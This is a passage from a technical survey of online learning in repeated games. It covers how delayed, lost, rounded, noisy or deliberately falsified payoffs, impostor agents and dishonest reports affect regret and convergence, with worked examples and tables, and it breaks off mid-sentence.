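Separate copies of an undelayed algorithm can also handle delays that vary. In each round, the player uses the lowest-numbered copy that isn't waiting for a payoff. Esposito and colleagues show that this gives regret of the same order as MAO-OMD in self-play. They also show that, against a hostile opponent, some patterns of delay increase the copies' regret by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+\log(\sigma_{\max}+1)}$, however the player divides the rounds among the copies. With 10 payoffs outstanding, that factor is 1.8. With a fixed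 delay, the copies share the rounds equally and avoid this increase.

If the two players' payoffs arrive at different times, the guarantee for self-play requires them to tell each other which payoffs they have received. Each player then uses a payoff only after the other has received its own from the same round. A dishonest opponent could stop the other player from learning by claiming that nothing has arrived. A player that suspects this can go back to using its payoffs as they arrive, which keeps the guarantee against arbitrary opponents but loses the one for self-play.

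Esposito and colleagues' results are purely theoretical. Players must know in advance how large their gradients can be and how fast those gradients can change. They must also find out what every action would have earned, not just the one they chose.

### Payoffs that never arrive

Unlike a late payoff, a lost one never corrects the player's prediction. *Learning in Games with Lossy Feedback* (Zhou, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2018) studies players who adjust continuous actions, such as prices or transmission power, by following the gradients of their payoffs. A player keeps its current action when a gradient is lost, and divides any gradient that arrives by the probability of arrival.

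If each gradient has a 70 per cent chance of arriving, the player divides those it receives by 0.7 and treats lost ones as zero. A gradient of 7 then counts as 10 when it arrives, so the average is still 7. Without this correction, a player that receives 90 per cent of its gradients would move three times as fast as one that receives 30 per cent, which could distort how they react to each other. However, the correction turns a constant gradient of 7 into a random one with a standard deviation of about 4.6, so loss has the same effect as gradient noise.

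Zhou and colleagues proved that the players' actions themselves, rather than their averages, converge to the set of Nash equilibria with probability 1, even if different players lose different payoffs or their losses are correlated. This also holds if the players have to estimate the probability that a payoff arrives from past data, or if the payoffs that arrive are noisy.

The proof covers variationally stable games, in which the players' gradients, taken together, always point towards equilibrium. This excludes matching pennies, whose gradients point around the equilibrium. The correction also works only if the chance of losing a gradient doesn't depend on its value. If a jammer blocked only positive gradients, the player would receive only negative ones and keep reducing its action.

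### Rounded payoffs

Rounding payoffs can stop learning altogether. *Learning in Games with Quantized Payoff Observations* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and Bambos, 2022) gives an example in which two players always receive the same payoff.

| | Second player: $b_1$ | Second player: $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| First player: $a_1$ | 99.1 | 100.9 |
| First player: $a_2$ | 100.9 | 99.1 |

The players do best if they settle on $a_1$ and $b_2$, or on $a_2$ and $b_1$. Each player uses exponential weights, a standard method that makes an action more likely the more it would have earned so far. If both players start with mixed strategies, each action's expected payoff lies between 99.1 and 100.9, which becomes 100 when rounded to the nearest even number. Both actions therefore look equally good in every round, so the players never change their strategies.

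Rounding to the nearest whole number can solve this. Suppose the first player starts by choosing $a_1$ with probability 0.8 and the second player starts by choosing $b_2$ with probability 0.8. Action $a_1$ then earns 100.54 on average and $a_2$ earns 99.46. After rounding, the first player sees 101 and 99, so it chooses $a_1$ more and more often. The second player likewise moves towards $b_2$, and they reach the equilibrium.

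However, they have to start close enough to it. If each player's probabilities are between about 22 and 78 per cent, all expected payoffs are between 99.5 and 100.5, so they still all round to 100 and neither player learns anything.

Lotidis and colleagues proved that this change is abrupt. They consider strict equilibria, where any player who deviates alone does worse. If the rounding step is below a threshold, players who start near such an equilibrium converge to it with high probability, and rounding slows them by at most a constant factor. Above the threshold, players may learn nothing. The threshold depends on the smallest payoff differences in the game, not on the amount of noise or the exact learning rule.

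Rounding with a step of $\ell$ changes each payoff by at most $\ell/2$, so if the best action leads by more than $\ell$, it still looks best after rounding. In the example, the lead at equilibrium is 1.8, so the best action still looks best with a step of 1 but may not with a step of 2. In continuous optimisation, by contrast, coarser rounding makes the result gradually worse.

The order of rounding and averaging also matters. Lotidis and colleagues show this with a second game, which replaces the first game's payoffs of 100.9 with 0.8 and 99.1 with 0.04. If the players start by playing $a_1$ and $b_2$ with probability 0.6 each, the first player's actions earn 0.496 and 0.344 on average. Both round to 0, and neither player learns. If the players instead round the payoffs in the table to 0 and 1 before averaging, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, and the players reach the equilibrium.

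Random rounding would help here, as it did in integer-valued consensus. A payoff of 0.496 would become 1 in 49.6 per cent of rounds, and a payoff of 0.344 would do so in 34.4 per cent, so the learner could gradually identify the better action. The rounding error would then be zero-mean noise instead of a permanent bias.

### Noisy payoffs and the last round

Noise with a mean of zero largely cancels out in the players' average strategies, but it can keep their current strategies away from equilibrium for as long as they play. This happens with optimistic learning in matching pennies. With a step size of $\eta$, each round reduces the squared distance to equilibrium by a fraction of only about $\eta^2$, while noise with a total variance of $\sigma^2$ across both players adds about $\eta^2\sigma^2$. The two effects balance when the mean squared distance is about $\sigma^2$, whatever the step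 size.

Separate learning rates solve this. The player uses a larger rate $\gamma$ for its prediction than the rate $\eta$ at which it learns from actual payoffs:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,\hat y_t+\gamma\,(\hat y_t-\hat y_{t-1})$$

where $\hat y_t$ is the noisy version of $y_t$. The pull towards equilibrium is now about $2\gamma\eta-\eta^2$, but the noise that builds up from round to round still depends only on $\eta$. If strategies can take any value, the balance is as follows.

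| Prediction rate $\gamma$ | Learning rate $\eta$ | Mean squared distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | $1.06\,\sigma^2$ |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | $1.00\,\sigma^2$ |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | $0.06\,\sigma^2$ |

The drawback is slower convergence. Without noise, halving the squared distance takes about 70 rounds in the first row and 365 in the third. To reach the equilibrium exactly, the players have to reduce both rates over time, with $\eta$ falling faster than $\gamma$.

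*Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively* (Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2020) proved that a closely related method with two rates converges in the last round despite noise, even in simple zero-sum games where a single rate can fail. *No-Regret Learning in Games with Noisy Feedback* (Hsieh, Antonakopoulos and colleagues, 2022) studied regret instead. With noise of a fixed size, its guarantees for self-play are similar to those against a hostile opponent, so most of the benefit of self-play disappears. If the noise shrinks along with the gradients, separate rates can keep regret constant.

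Players can also change their own payoffs on purpose. In payoff perturbation, each player subtracts a small penalty for moving away from a reference strategy. If $r$ is the first player's reference and $\mu$ the strength of the penalty, its rule in matching pennies becomes

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\big(\hat y_t-\mu\,(x_t-r)\big)$$

The penalty stops the circling without any prediction, but it also moves the point where the players settle. With $\mu=0.1$ and both references at 0.5, they settle at about $x=0.054$ and $y=-0.045$, a tenth as far from the true equilibrium as the references are. If they make these strategies their new references, they next settle at a hundredth of the original distance. Noise makes them fluctuate around each of these points with a mean squared distance of about $\eta\sigma^2/(2\mu-\eta)$, so here smaller steps do reduce the fluctuation.

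*Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games* (Abe, Ariu and colleagues, 2024) updates the references at fixed intervals in this way. It proves that the last-round strategies approach a Nash equilibrium at a guaranteed rate, with or without noise, in a class of games that includes two-player zero-sum games.

*A Unified Variational Design of Predictive Mirror Descent in Convex Games* (Pan, Li and Zhu, 2026) also bounds the error at the end of play under random noise, for a method in which players use a running memory of past gradients to make predictions. The guarantee holds only for a limited period and while the players stay near a stable equilibrium. The paper also bounds the probability that they leave that neighbourhood. Matching pennies doesn't meet the stability condition, because its gradients don't point towards the equilibrium.

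All these results about the last round hold only if the other players also follow the algorithm and the noise has a mean of zero. If the first player's observed payoff for heads is always 0.1 too high and its payoff for tails 0.1 too low, optimistic learning settles at $y=-0.1$ instead of 0, and the second player ends up choosing heads only 45 per cent of the time. An attacker who falsifies payoffs can create this kind of bias deliberately.

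## Falsified payoffs and dishonest players in games

In a repeated game, the harm from dishonest play or falsified payoffs depends on how much the attacker alters and for which players. Tsuchiya and colleagues therefore give each player a corruption budget and study how regret grows with these budgets.

### What the budget counts

In their model, an algorithm recommends a mixed strategy $\hat x_i^t$ to player $i$ in round $t$, but the player may use a different one, $x_i^t$. Each of the player's actions has a true expected payoff between −1 and 1. The player should observe the list of these payoffs, $u_i^t$, but may see an altered list, $\tilde u_i^t$. Two budgets limit the alterations:

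$$\sum_t\|x_i^t-\hat x_i^t\|_1\le\hat C_i,\qquad \sum_t\|u_i^t-\tilde u_i^t\|_\infty\le\tilde C_i$$

The strategy budget $\hat C_i$ adds up the changes in all the action probabilities, while the payoff budget $\tilde C_i$ counts only the largest change in any action's payoff in each round. Suppose the algorithm assigns heads a probability of 0.5 in matching pennies, but the player chooses heads with probability 0.6. The probabilities of heads and tails are each off by 0.1, which adds 0.2 to $\hat C_i$ per round, or 2,000 over 10,000 rounds.

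If someone tampers with the report of a payoff, the player still earns the true amount, but if the game itself changes for a round, the player earns the altered amount. Tsuchiya and colleagues define regret for both cases. The figures below use true payoffs unless noted, because these measure the harm from tampering.

### Learning more slowly when payoffs jump

Optimistic learning is fast only while the opponent changes its strategy slowly. A 2015 method by Syrgkanis and colleagues protects against faster-changing opponents by switching to a slower algorithm once the player has seen too much change. An opponent who misbehaves early and then plays honestly can trigger this switch and leave the player with a regret bound of order $\sqrt T$. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* also has a bound of this order against any opponent. For two players with two actions each and payoffs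 between 0 and 1, that bound is about 35,000 over a million rounds.

Tsuchiya and colleagues instead slow the learning gradually. Each player chooses an action with a probability proportional to $e^{\eta G}$, where $G$ is the action's total observed payoff with the latest one counted twice. The learning rate is

$$\eta_t=\sqrt{\frac{\ell/2}{\ell+\sum_{s<t}\|\tilde u^s-\tilde u^{s-1}\|_\infty^2}}$$

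where $\ell$ is the logarithm of the number of actions, or 4 if that is larger. The rate starts at about 0.71. After 100 rounds in which payoffs change by 0.1 each time, it is still 0.63. If they jump between −1 and 1 in every round instead, it falls to 0.07. The player doesn't need to know any of the budgets.

Let $m_x$ and $m_y$ be the two players' numbers of actions, and let $C_i=2\hat C_i+2\tilde C_i$. In a two-player zero-sum game, the first player's regret is then at most of the order

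$$\sqrt{\big(\log(m_xm_y)+C_x+C_y\big)\log m_x}+C_x$$

Without corruption, this is a constant. The square root is always at most of order $\sqrt{T\log m_x}$, so an honest player with true payoffs keeps the usual guarantee against any opponent.

The proof uses the link between movement and prediction errors that makes optimistic learning fast in self-play. A player's movement is the sum of the squared changes in its recommended strategy. Its regret in observed payoffs is at most the square root of the opponent's movement plus the corruption, up to logarithms, minus a term proportional to its own movement. Adding the two players' bounds leaves a term for corruption minus a multiple of the total movement, because the subtracted terms grow faster than the square roots.

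In a zero-sum game, however, the sum of the players' regrets can't be negative, so the total movement is at most of the order of the corruption plus a logarithm. Substituting this limit into each player's own bound gives the square root above.

### Why false reports cost more than a dishonest opponent

Suppose the game lasts a million rounds and someone alters one item by 10,000 in total. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper bounds on the first player's regret are as follows.

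| Item altered | Order of the first player's regret |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| The opponent's strategy | 100 |
| The payoffs the opponent observes | 100 |
| The first player's own strategy | 10,000 |
| The payoffs the first player observes | 10,000 |

A dishonest opponent does limited harm because the player sees the true results and can respond to them. In a zero-sum game, the player's total payoff is also at least its total equilibrium payoff minus its regret, so the opponent can't gain more than that regret by deviating. The constants in the proof raise the figure of 100 to at least 1,600. The corresponding figure for false payoffs is at least 20,000, so a large gap remains.

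A player that sees false payoffs learns to choose actions that suit those payoffs rather than the real ones. Suppose action A always earns 0.01 and action B always earns 0, but an attacker swaps the two reports, using 0.01 of its budget per round. The player soon chooses B almost every time and loses 0.01 per round, so over a million rounds the budget used and the regret are both about 10,000. Lowering the learning rate doesn't help, because the false payoffs are the same every round.

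No other algorithm can avoid this loss without giving up its guarantee for honest play. The player would see the same payoffs in an honest game where B really is better, and in that game it must choose B almost every time to keep its regret low.

Tsuchiya and colleagues prove several lower bounds that hold for every learning method. In one game, all the first player's actions earn 1 except the last, which earns 0. Forcing the player to use the last action shifts all its probability there, which uses 2 units of the strategy budget and lowers the payoff by 1. A budget of 10,000 therefore causes a regret of 5,000, so no method can avoid regret that grows linearly with a player's own deviation.

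Another lower bound shows that an opponent's deviation must sometimes cause regret of order $\sqrt{\hat C}$, where $\hat C$ is the budget. The proof uses a game in which one of the second player's three actions is always best for that player. If the second player's algorithm often recommends the other two actions, the second player has high regret. If the algorithm rarely recommends them, an attacker can force the second player to choose between them unpredictably, and the first player can't guess which will come next. At least one player therefore has regret of this order under the strategies their algorithms recommend.

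Altered payoffs do much less harm if the first player actually receives them in that round, because the player then isn't misled about its payoffs. Its regret grows only with the square root of its payoff budget, and Tsuchiya and colleagues prove a matching lower bound.

Tsuchiya and colleagues argue that the guarantees give players a reason to follow the algorithm, since deviating harms a player more than it harms the opponent. This is convincing for zero-sum games, but in other games higher regret doesn't always mean a lower payoff. In the following game, the first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

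| | Second player: L | Second player: R |
|---|---|---|
| First player: U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| First player: D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

U is better for the first player whatever the second does, so honest learners settle on U and L, and the first player earns 1. If the first player always plays D instead, the second player learns to play R, and the first player's payoff doubles to 2, even though its regret is 1 per round because U would have earned 3 against R.

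### More players and unknown payoff ranges

For games with more than two players, Tsuchiya and colleagues bound swap regret, the stricter measure from the first section. Each player runs a separate learner for each of its actions, and that learner recommends what to play in place of the action. The player then looks for a strategy that all the recommendations together leave unchanged.

For example, suppose the learner for action A recommends A with probability 0.9 and B with 0.1, while the learner for B recommends A with 0.3 and B with 0.7. The player chooses A with probability 0.75, because the probability moving from A to B (0.75 × 0.1) then equals the probability moving from B to A (0.25 × 0.3). Each learner also has its own learning rate. With a shared rate, Tsuchiya and colleagues could only prove that regret in observed payoffs grew linearly with falsified payoffs.

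For $n$ players with at most $m$ actions each, the swap regret of player $i$ is at most of the order

$$nm^{5/2}\log T+m\sqrt{\big(\hat S(n+\sqrt m)+\tilde S\sqrt m\big)\log T}+C_i$$

where $\hat S$ and $\tilde S$ are the sums of all players' strategy and payoff budgets. The asymmetry is the same as with two players, but the guarantee is much weaker. With five players, ten actions each and a million rounds, the first term is already about 21,800 before constants. If the other players deviate by 10,000 in total, they add about 10,600.

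*Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) extends this work from the players' average strategies to their current ones. For games that meet a condition on the players' regrets, its guarantee under limited deviations is similar to the one without deviations. It cites the work of Tsuchiya and colleagues as the only earlier study of such deviations known to its authors.

All these algorithms assume that players know the range of possible payoffs. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito, 2026) removes this assumption. Its regret bound for zero-sum games is proportional to the gap between the highest and lowest payoff. With the payoffs of 99.1 and 100.9 from the earlier rounding example, the bound therefore scales with 1.8 instead of 100.9. In zero-sum games, the bound still grows only with the square root of the opponent's total deviation, but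 the version for more players has no such guarantee.

### Frictions as part of the budget

A player who uses a rounded, old or missing payoff is also learning from a false one, so Tsuchiya and colleagues' bound can cover these frictions if they count towards the payoff budget. This conversion is original arithmetic, not a published result. It adds up each round's largest difference between the true payoffs and those the player uses. Rounding to the nearest point on a grid of width $w$ changes a payoff by at most $w/2$, so over $T$ rounds it uses at most $Tw/2$ of the budget. The table applies the same method to 10,000 rounds with payoffs between −1 and 1.

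| Friction | Payoff the player uses | Budget used, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to the nearest 0.01 | The rounded one | 50 |
| 30% of payoffs lost | Zero | About 3,000 |
| 30% lost, payoffs change by up to 0.001 per round | The last one to arrive | About 4 on average |
| 10 rounds' delay, payoffs change by up to 0.001 per round | The one from 10 rounds ago | About 110 |
| 10 rounds' delay, payoffs can change by any amount | The one from 10 rounds ago | About 20,000 |

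Delayed and lost messages do much less harm in self-play than against a hostile opponent, because the harm depends mainly on how fast the other players change their strategies.

If several frictions and an attack alter the same payoffs, their budgets add up, because the total error can't exceed the sum of the separate errors. For example, rounding and a 10-round delay in self-play, together with an attacker who alters payoffs by 500, produce a total error of at most 660. The resulting guarantee is valid but often far too pessimistic, because the sum doesn't account for errors in opposite directions cancelling.

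The difference can be large under delay. A player who always uses the payoff from ten rounds ago eventually counts every payoff except the last ten, so its running total for an action is never off by more than 10, even if the budget used is 20,000. The previous section's bound for delay alone was of order 332. Random rounding to the same grid of 0.01 could use up to 100 of the budget, but its errors cancel on average, so the running total has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. Tsuchiya and colleagues accordingly treat zero-mean noise as a different problem from corruption.

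Adding budgets also can't show whether a friction strengthens an attack. In the next table, a player has two actions, A and B. An attacker alters a payoff, which the player then receives rounded to the nearest whole number. A player who sees equal payoffs chooses each action half the time. The last five columns give the average loss per round and the interaction effect.

| True payoffs of A and B | Attack | Neither | Rounding | Attack | Both | Interaction effect |
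|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.3 | Lowers A by 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | +0.15 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | Raises B by 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.10 |

In the first case, A would still be ahead after the attack without rounding, but the attack pushes A's payoff below 0.5, so both payoffs round to 0. In the second, both payoffs round to 0 with or without the attack, so rounding hides the false lead that would have misled the player. Rounding can therefore make an attack of the same size either more or less harmful.

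No published regret bound appears to cover delayed and falsified payoffs together. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay alone adds to regret when payoffs follow fixed probabilities but multiplies regret when an adversary chooses them. An attacker who can time its false reports to match the delay may therefore increase regret in self-play by more than the sum of the budgets suggests. The linear term for false payoffs still limits the harm if the conversion counts every old payoff in full, but that count may be too large for the limit to be useful.

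### What it costs to steer learners

Someone who controls payoffs may want to steer players towards particular actions, not just raise their regret. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator who can add to the players' payoffs but can't reduce them. The mediator may want to help the players, but an attacker could use the same method to bring about a worse outcome.

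Suppose two players each earn 1 if both choose X, 0.8 if both choose Y and nothing if they choose differently. An attacker wants both to choose Y. It pays 0.05 to any player who chooses Y, and another 1 if the other player chooses X.

| Other player's action | Earnings from X | Earnings from Y, with payments |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1.05 |
| Y | 0 | 0.85 |

Y is now better in both cases, so players with low regret must eventually choose it nearly all the time. When both choose Y, the attacker doesn't pay the extra 1 and pays each of them only 0.05 per round. Even without the payments, neither player would gain by switching from Y alone, because both choosing Y is an equilibrium of the original game.

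The attacker can use a smaller bonus in longer games, but cannot shrink it too fast, because players may ignore a small advantage for a long time without much regret. If $R$ bounds each of the $n$ players' regret over $T$ rounds, Zhang and colleagues set the bonus to $\sqrt{4nR/T}$. The average payment to each player and the distance from the target are each at most twice this amount. For $R$ of order $\sqrt T$, both bounds fall like $T^{-1/4}$, so total payments grow no faster than order $T^{3/4}$. With two players and $R=\sqrt T$, the bound on the average payment is 0.57 over 10,000 rounds and 0.18 over a million.

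No fixed total budget $B$ is enough. In Zhang and colleagues' proof, players with regret of at most $2\sqrt T$ can keep playing the other equilibrium in all but $B^2+2B$ rounds. With $B=10$, the mediator could influence at most 120 rounds, however long the game lasts.

These results concern games in which players choose once per round and the target is an equilibrium without random choices. If the target equilibrium includes random choices, the mediator may also have to recommend actions to players. In games with several moves, such as poker, a mediator who sees only the moves actually made may need payments that grow with the length of the game. In that setting, the average payment and the distance from the target under Zhang and colleagues' method both shrink only at the rate $T^{-1/8}$.

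Low regret doesn't protect players from this kind of manipulation. In the example, each player earns 0.8 instead of 1, but its regret is nearly zero because it would earn less by changing only its own action. If players see the payoffs of all their actions, low regret does limit which outcomes an attacker can reach with a small budget. If one player could earn 0.2 more by leaving the target, the attacker has to use at least 0.1 of the payoff budget in every round to hide that advantage.

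In *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing*, Ma, Wu and Zhu (2021) study a designer who can raise or lower payoffs while players receive limited feedback. Their algorithms make the players choose a target combination of actions in all but a vanishing share of rounds, and the average change to the payoffs players receive also tends to zero. Limited feedback can help the designer, because if players see only the payoffs of the actions they take, the designer can leave the target's payoffs unchanged and falsify others only when someone tries them. The algorithms worked in simulations of four classic games, and Ma and colleagues note that both a benevolent designer and a malicious attacker could use them.

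In Zhang and colleagues' formula, the bound on the payment needed to steer players grows with the square root of their regret, so a friction that slows learning raises it. A delay of ten rounds multiplied the regret bound against a hostile opponent by about 3.3. With two players and a million rounds, this raises the bound on the average payment from 0.18 to 0.33. Players who learn slowly are harder to exploit in this way, although they also respond more slowly to everything else. These are upper bounds, so a better steering method might not have to pay more.

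### Conventions and small mistakes

Dishonest neighbours can also decide which of two conventions a network adopts. *Security Against Impersonation Attacks in Distributed Systems* (Brown, Borowski and Marden, 2017) studies agents who choose between conventions x and y. For each neighbour, an agent earns $1+\alpha$ if both choose x, 1 if both choose y, and nothing if they differ. Total payoff is highest if everyone chooses x, but an agent whose neighbours all choose y would lose by switching alone.

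Log-linear learning lets the agents escape from the worse convention. In each step, one randomly chosen agent updates. If x would earn it $U_x$ and y would earn it $U_y$, it chooses x with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta U_x}}{e^{\beta U_x}+e^{\beta U_y}}$$

A larger $\beta$ makes mistakes rarer. The randomness in this rule has the same effect as adding independent Gumbel noise, with a standard deviation of about $1.28/\beta$, to each payoff and then always picking the higher result.

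An outcome is strictly stochastically stable if the agents spend nearly all their time there once mistakes are rare enough. Formally, for every $\epsilon>0$, the probability that the agents are in that outcome exceeds $1-\epsilon$ for all sufficiently large $\beta$ and all sufficiently late times.

On a ring, each agent has two neighbours. If everyone chooses y, the first agent to switch to x gives up a payoff of 2. Its neighbours then each have one neighbour on x and one on y, and prefer x because it earns $1+\alpha$ instead of 1. A single mistake can therefore spread x around the whole ring. If everyone chooses x, the first agent to switch to y gives up $2+2\alpha$, and its neighbours still prefer x. An agent makes a mistake that lowers its payoff by $c$ with probability about $e^{-\beta c}$, so when mistakes are rare, the agents leave y far more easily than x and end up with x.

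### One random impostor is as good as nine

An impostor poses as an extra neighbour who always chooses y, so the agent beside it earns 1 more from choosing y. An attacker with $k$ impostors can leave them beside the same agents, place them beside random agents at each step, or move them in response to the agents' latest choices. On a ring of ten agents, the attacker can make everyone settle on y in the long run if $\alpha$, the advantage of x, is below the threshold in the table.

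| Impostors | Fixed, well placed | Random | Moved in response to the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effects of fixed impostors add up. If everyone chooses x, the ten links are worth $10(1+\alpha)$ in total, counting each link once. If everyone chooses y, the links are worth 10 and the impostors add $k$. The agents settle on y if $10+k$ is larger than $10(1+\alpha)$, that is, if $\alpha<k/10$. The attacker can reach this threshold only by spreading the impostors as evenly as possible.

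With random impostors, an agent about to leave x will sometimes have an impostor beside it, which reduces the payoff it gives up from $2+2\alpha$ to $1+2\alpha$. The next agent may also have an impostor beside it, and would then prefer y. An agent about to leave y will sometimes have no impostor beside it and still gives up 2. Leaving x is therefore easier than leaving y if $1+2\alpha<2$, or $\alpha<0.5$.

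The number of random impostors doesn't affect this threshold as long as at least one agent is free of them in each step. With one impostor, an agent has an impostor beside it in a tenth of its updates, and with nine, in nine tenths. This changes the chance of a mistake by a factor of nine at most, which becomes negligible next to the exponential effect of $\beta$. Brown and colleagues prove that the number is irrelevant to the threshold on every network, not only rings.

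Nine impostors should still bring the agents to y faster than one would. Brown and colleagues simulated how long a ten-agent ring with $\beta=2$ takes to first reach y, and concluded that the long-run thresholds are a poor guide to these times. A single random impostor took nearly a hundred times as long with $\alpha=0.6$ as with $\alpha=0.4$. A single fixed impostor took at least twice as long as a random one when $\alpha$ was 0.4 or more.

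More links among the agents make fixed impostors less effective. On any network, the threshold for fixed impostors is at most their number divided by the number of links. Ten agents who are all linked to one another have 45 links, so nine fixed impostors can't succeed unless $\alpha$ is below 0.2, whereas on the ring they succeed up to 0.9.

*The Impact of Complex and Informed Adversarial Behavior in Graphical Coordination Games* (Paarporn, Canty and colleagues, 2019) measures separately how much an attacker gains from knowing the network and from being able to move its impostors. The attacker wants to reduce the agents' total earnings, and can also promote action x to some agents so that neighbours disagree. On a large ring with $\alpha=0.5$, an attacker who neither knows the network nor moves its impostors does no damage until it can reach half the agents. If it can move them, it can reduce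 earnings by a third with any number of impostors. Moving the impostors is worth more than knowing the network when the budget is small, but less when the budget exceeds half the agents.

If each agent on the ring is also linked to the agents two places away, an attacker that doesn't know the network can do no damage when $\alpha=0.5$, whether or not it moves its impostors.

### How much noise an impostor needs

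Stochastic stability describes what happens as noise disappears, so it doesn't measure how much damage an impostor does with ordinary noise. For a small ring with a fixed impostor, that damage can be calculated from a formula that Brown and colleagues use, in which the long-run probability of each combination of choices is proportional to $e^{\beta\Phi}$. Here $\Phi$ is the total value of the links, counted once each, plus 1 for every agent who chooses y beside an impostor. The table applies this formula to three agents with $\alpha=0.375$, just above the threshold of one third for a single fixed impostor.

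| $\beta$ | Equivalent payoff noise | Share choosing y, no impostor | Share choosing y, one impostor | Damage, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 42% | 49% | 7 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 10% | 44% | 34 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 1% | 38% | 37 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0% | 8% | 8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

In the limit without noise, the impostor does no lasting damage. With moderate noise, it moves more than a third of all choices to y. With a lot of noise, the agents choose almost at random, and the impostor again makes little difference. The interaction effect of noise is positive in every noisy row but largest at an intermediate level.

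Brown and colleagues' calculations for the same ring also show that less noise can make one type of impostor fail and another succeed. As noise decreases, a fixed impostor converts a smaller share of the agents, while a randomly placed one converts a larger share, because 0.375 is below the random impostor's threshold of 0.5. Their results on noise cover only small rings and a single learning rule, and there is no general formula for ordinary noise when impostors move.

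### Protection against one attack can help another

A network designer can resist impostors by making the agents overvalue x. Paarporn, Alizadeh and Marden (2019), in *A risk-security tradeoff in graphical coordination games*, examine how much this harms the network if the attacker does something else. They distinguish the true advantage of x from the perceived advantage that the designer builds into the agents' learning rule.

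In a broad attack, every agent gets one impostor, which promotes either x or y. In a focused attack, the attacker forces some of the agents to choose x or y permanently. Paarporn and colleagues measure the loss as a share of the best total earnings still possible, and take the worst case over all networks and all attacks of each kind. If the true advantage is 0.5, their formulas give the following results.

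| Perceived advantage of x | Worst loss from a broad attack | Worst loss from a focused attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 14% |
| 1 | 33% | 25% |
| Just above 1.5 | 0% | 40% |

The 67 per cent figure comes from an example with three agents in a line. One impostor promotes x to the agent at one end, and two others promote y to the middle agent and the agent at the other end. The agents may then settle on x, y and y. Only one link then has matching choices, and it is worth 1 to each side. If all three agents chose x, both links would be worth 1.5 to each side.

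Overvaluing x prevents this but causes mistakes when some agents really can't change. Suppose an agent has three neighbours, one forced to choose x and two forced to choose y. Choosing x earns it 1.5 and choosing y earns it 2. If it perceives x's advantage as 1.6, it values x at 2.6 and chooses x, which loses a quarter of the possible earnings.

No single setting avoids both risks, but choosing the setting at random improves the trade-off considerably. There is no reason to undervalue x, because doing so increases the risk from focused attacks and never reduces the risk from broad ones. All these figures are again for vanishing noise.

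The best defence also depends on what the attacker wants. In *Exploiting an Adversary's Intentions in Graphical Coordination Games* (Collins and Brown, 2020), a designer chooses the links before an attacker places its impostors. A malicious attacker wants to reduce total earnings, whereas an advertiser wants as many agents as possible to choose y, including those without neighbours. Against an advertiser, the designer can concentrate the links among a few agents and leave the rest unlinked. The advertiser then uses its impostors on the unlinked agents, who are easy to convert and whose conversion reduces total earnings only slightly.

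In one example, a line of agents keeps every linked agent on x against fewer than 117 impostors, whichever goal the attacker has. If the designer knows that the attacker is an advertiser, a densely linked group raises this limit to 183. Planning for a malicious attacker hardly reduces earnings when the attacker is weak and the network is large. If the attacker is moderately strong, however, it can sacrifice a substantial part of the earnings that the designer could have protected by knowing the attacker's goal.

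## Players and reinforcement learners who rely on each other's reports

In many games on networks, a player's best action depends on the actions of distant players, which it learns about only from its neighbours. A neighbour can mislead it by lying about someone's actions, without changing its payoffs. False reports can also mislead reinforcement learners who pool their experience.

### Estimating actions that a player can't see

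*Attack-Resilient Distributed Algorithms for Exponential Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Feng and Hu, 2020) uses a market with six firms that sell the same product. The price is 720 minus the firms' total output, and their unit costs are 10, 14, 18, 22, 26 and 30. At the Nash equilibrium, they produce 110, 106, 102, 98, 94 and 90 units, and the price is 120.

Each firm hears from only some of the others, so it keeps an estimate of every firm's output and shares these estimates with its neighbours. Let $x_i$ be firm $i$'s output, $b_i$ its unit cost and $v_{ij}$ its estimate of firm $j$'s output. Feng and Hu's firms adjust continuously, but in separate rounds the two coupled updates would be

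$$x_i\leftarrow x_i-\eta\Big(2x_i+\sum_{j\ne i}v_{ij}+b_i-720\Big),\qquad v_{ij}\leftarrow v_{ij}+\xi\sum_{k\in N_i}(v_{kj}-v_{ij})$$

where $N_i$ are the firm's neighbours, and $\eta$ and $\xi$ are learning rates. The update on the left is a gradient step that raises the firm's profit if its estimates are right. The one on the right moves its estimates of the other firms towards those of its neighbours. Each firm is supposed to report its own output truthfully, so that $v_{jj}=x_j$, and this information spreads from neighbour to neighbour.

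A firm can profit by breaking that rule. Suppose firm 1 convinces the others that it makes 200 units. They cut their combined output from 490 to 415, and firm 1's best response is to make 147.5 units. Its profit rises from 12,100 to about 21,800, and buyers pay 157.5 per unit instead of 120.

The other firms could notice that the reported outputs imply a price of only 105, which is below the actual price. From the gap, they could work out that the reports overstate total output by 52.5 units, but not which firm is lying. Gadjov and Pavel (2021) explain in *Resilient Nash Equilibrium Seeking in the Partial Information Setting* that, in games generally, a player can detect a lie by comparing its actual cost with the cost its estimates imply, but usually can't identify the liar.

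### How delay destabilises the estimates

Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Nash Equilibrium in Non-cooperative Quadratic Games Under Delayed Information Exchange*, study players whose messages are $\tau$ rounds old. The network may cause this delay, or players may hide their latest actions to protect their privacy. Instead of taking gradient steps, these players choose the best action against their current estimates. Player $i$ updates its estimate of player $j$'s action by

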